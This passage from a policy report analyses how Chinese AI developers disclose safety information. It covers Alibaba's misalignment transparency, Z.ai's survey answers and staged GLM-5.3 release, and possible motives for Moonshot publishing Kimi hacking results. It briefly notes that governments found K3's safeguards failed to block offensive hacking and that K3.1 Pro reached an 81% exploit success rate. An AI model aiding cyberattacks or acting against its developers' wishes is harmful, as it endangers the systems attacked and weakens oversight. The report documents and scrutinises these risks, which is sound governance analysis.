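Comparing an open model with closed ones also understates the added risk, because Moonshot cannot monitor or withdraw a downloaded copy. A model can be behind the frontier and still be the strongest tool attackers can run in private. Maier adds that outsiders cannot check Moonshot's comparison because it depends on an internal benchmark.

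### Alibaba's disclosures and the closed Qwen4-Max

Alibaba published the architecture and benchmark scores of Qwen 3 in 2025 but earned none of the Foundation Model Transparency Index's ten points for risks and safeguards. By July 2026, it had improved in at least one respect. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said it was more open than its peers about misalignment propensity, a model's tendency to act against the wishes of its developer or users.

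They also noted that Alibaba's models did better than expected on safety benchmarks, and that the company had two layers of safety work, by the Qwen team and by Alibaba's security team. Alibaba received a C- for current harms, ahead of Meta's D-. But it still got an F for risk assessment, so its openness about misalignment did not make up for weak evidence that it tested for dangerous capabilities. Alibaba did not return the Institute's survey, which could have filled some gaps.

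In mid-November 2026, Alibaba launched its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, and claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Alibaba did not release the weights, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. It is unclear whether Alibaba published a system card or risk-test results with the model, so its documentation cannot be judged better or worse than that of Qwen 3.

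Qwen4-Max's weights are closed, so outsiders depend more on what Alibaba publishes about it. Alibaba also cannot use the EU's open-source exemption for the model, so it would have to produce more documentation to offer it in Europe, but it would not have to publish any of the extra documents.

### Z.ai's survey answers and staged release

Z.ai was the only Chinese company to return the Future of Life Institute's survey for the July 2026 index. The survey covers whistleblowing, outside testing before release, internal use of models, and safety practices, frameworks and teams. Reviewers called Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers. They credited it with incident response systems, measures against threats from internal use, and some safety research built into its products.

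Z.ai answered the survey, which includes 16 questions on whistleblowing, but still received an F for governance, below Alibaba's D-, and a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba. The reviewers found no clear governance structure and no whistleblowing channel at Z.ai. They also judged that its overall rating mostly reflected Chinese regulation.

The Future of Life Institute used the same words about regulation for Alibaba and DeepSeek, and gave all three companies the same recommendations. It called their reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for controlling highly advanced AI. The identical wording suggests the reviewers had little evidence to distinguish the three companies on these points.

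AI Safety in China, the newsletter of Beijing-based Concordia AI, reported in September 2026 that Z.ai had released its next model, GLM-5.3, in stages. In a staged release, a developer gives some users access first and widens it later. This can be a substantial safeguard for an open-weight model, because the developer can still change its mind until it posts the weights. In the 11 days between K3's launch and Moonshot's deadline for posting the weights, two governments found that the model's safeguards did not block offensive hacking.

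It has not been established who received early access to GLM-5.3, what they tested or which results would have delayed the next stage of its release, so it is unclear how much the stages achieved. A published safety framework could set such conditions in advance, but none from Z.ai has been found, although the company promised one in Seoul.

### Why companies disclose without a clear legal duty

EU law is a weak explanation for why Moonshot published its hacking results. A company trying to satisfy the AI Act would start with the training summary, and Article 55 does not require it to publish risk tests. California's SB 53 has a much higher compute threshold than the EU law, so it probably does not apply to K3.

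The only direct evidence of Moonshot's motive is its stated aim of not extending the frontier. Companies tend to give the most flattering reason, so it is worth checking whether the other pressures on Moonshot fit the timing and what Alibaba and Z.ai did.

**Foreign customers.** Moonshot and its competitors have many users abroad. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened to cut some of these ties, saying the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies, was "on the table", and 76 companies signed an open letter in defence of open-weight models, as Uren reported.

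A company in that position has good reason to look responsible, but there is no direct evidence that any customer asked Moonshot for the hacking results. Customers' needs are a better explanation for Moonshot's warning that K3 is too proactive than for those results, because the warning came with practical advice for developers.

President Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI in a speech on 17 July 2026, the day after K3's launch. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and argues that China has not decided how to balance openness and control. In July, regulators led by the Ministry of Commerce were considering export controls on advanced models and had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to the OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026).

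In mid-October, about a week before the K3.1 Pro launch, China published draft controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. The draft came out too late to explain why Moonshot removed security data from two stages of training, though the company could have anticipated the controls. The draft may have influenced how Moonshot presented the change. *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, highlighted the limits on cyberattacks. This shows that the message was welcome, but not that officials had asked for it.

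The export controls may have little to do with safety documentation. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* was unsure whether Beijing was worried about dangerous models or about losing its technology to foreigners. AI Safety in China concluded that the draft would not end open-weight releases. Publishing the results could also have worked against Moonshot, since the draft would restrict the kind of ability shown by an 81% success rate at exploiting flaws. If state pressure were the main cause, Alibaba and Z.ai should have felt it first, because regulators had consulted both. Z.ai's staged release fits this explanation, but no comparable step by Alibaba is known.

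Moonshot was planning a stock-market listing. *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) links to a report that Moonshot's executives were trying to settle a dispute with a shareholder before the listing. Investors might value a company less if its model helped with a major cyberattack, but no source connects the listing to the disclosure. Alibaba has been listed in New York since 2014 and still has not published a safety framework, so a listing alone is not enough to make a company publish one.

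**Scrutiny after K3** is the explanation that best fits the timing. Moonshot launched K3 in July without any hacking test results, and within a week two governments had published their own. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable and of having access to export-controlled Nvidia chips. In its next major release, Moonshot measured the hacking risk that the two governments had tested and explained what it had done about it.

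The sequence is only circumstantial evidence, and the scores suggest that Moonshot also had a simpler reason to publish. K3.1 Pro's hacking ability had risen so sharply that outsiders would probably have noticed soon after downloading it. Publishing the figures let Moonshot present 81% as the result of restraint before someone else could present it as an alarming increase from 33%.
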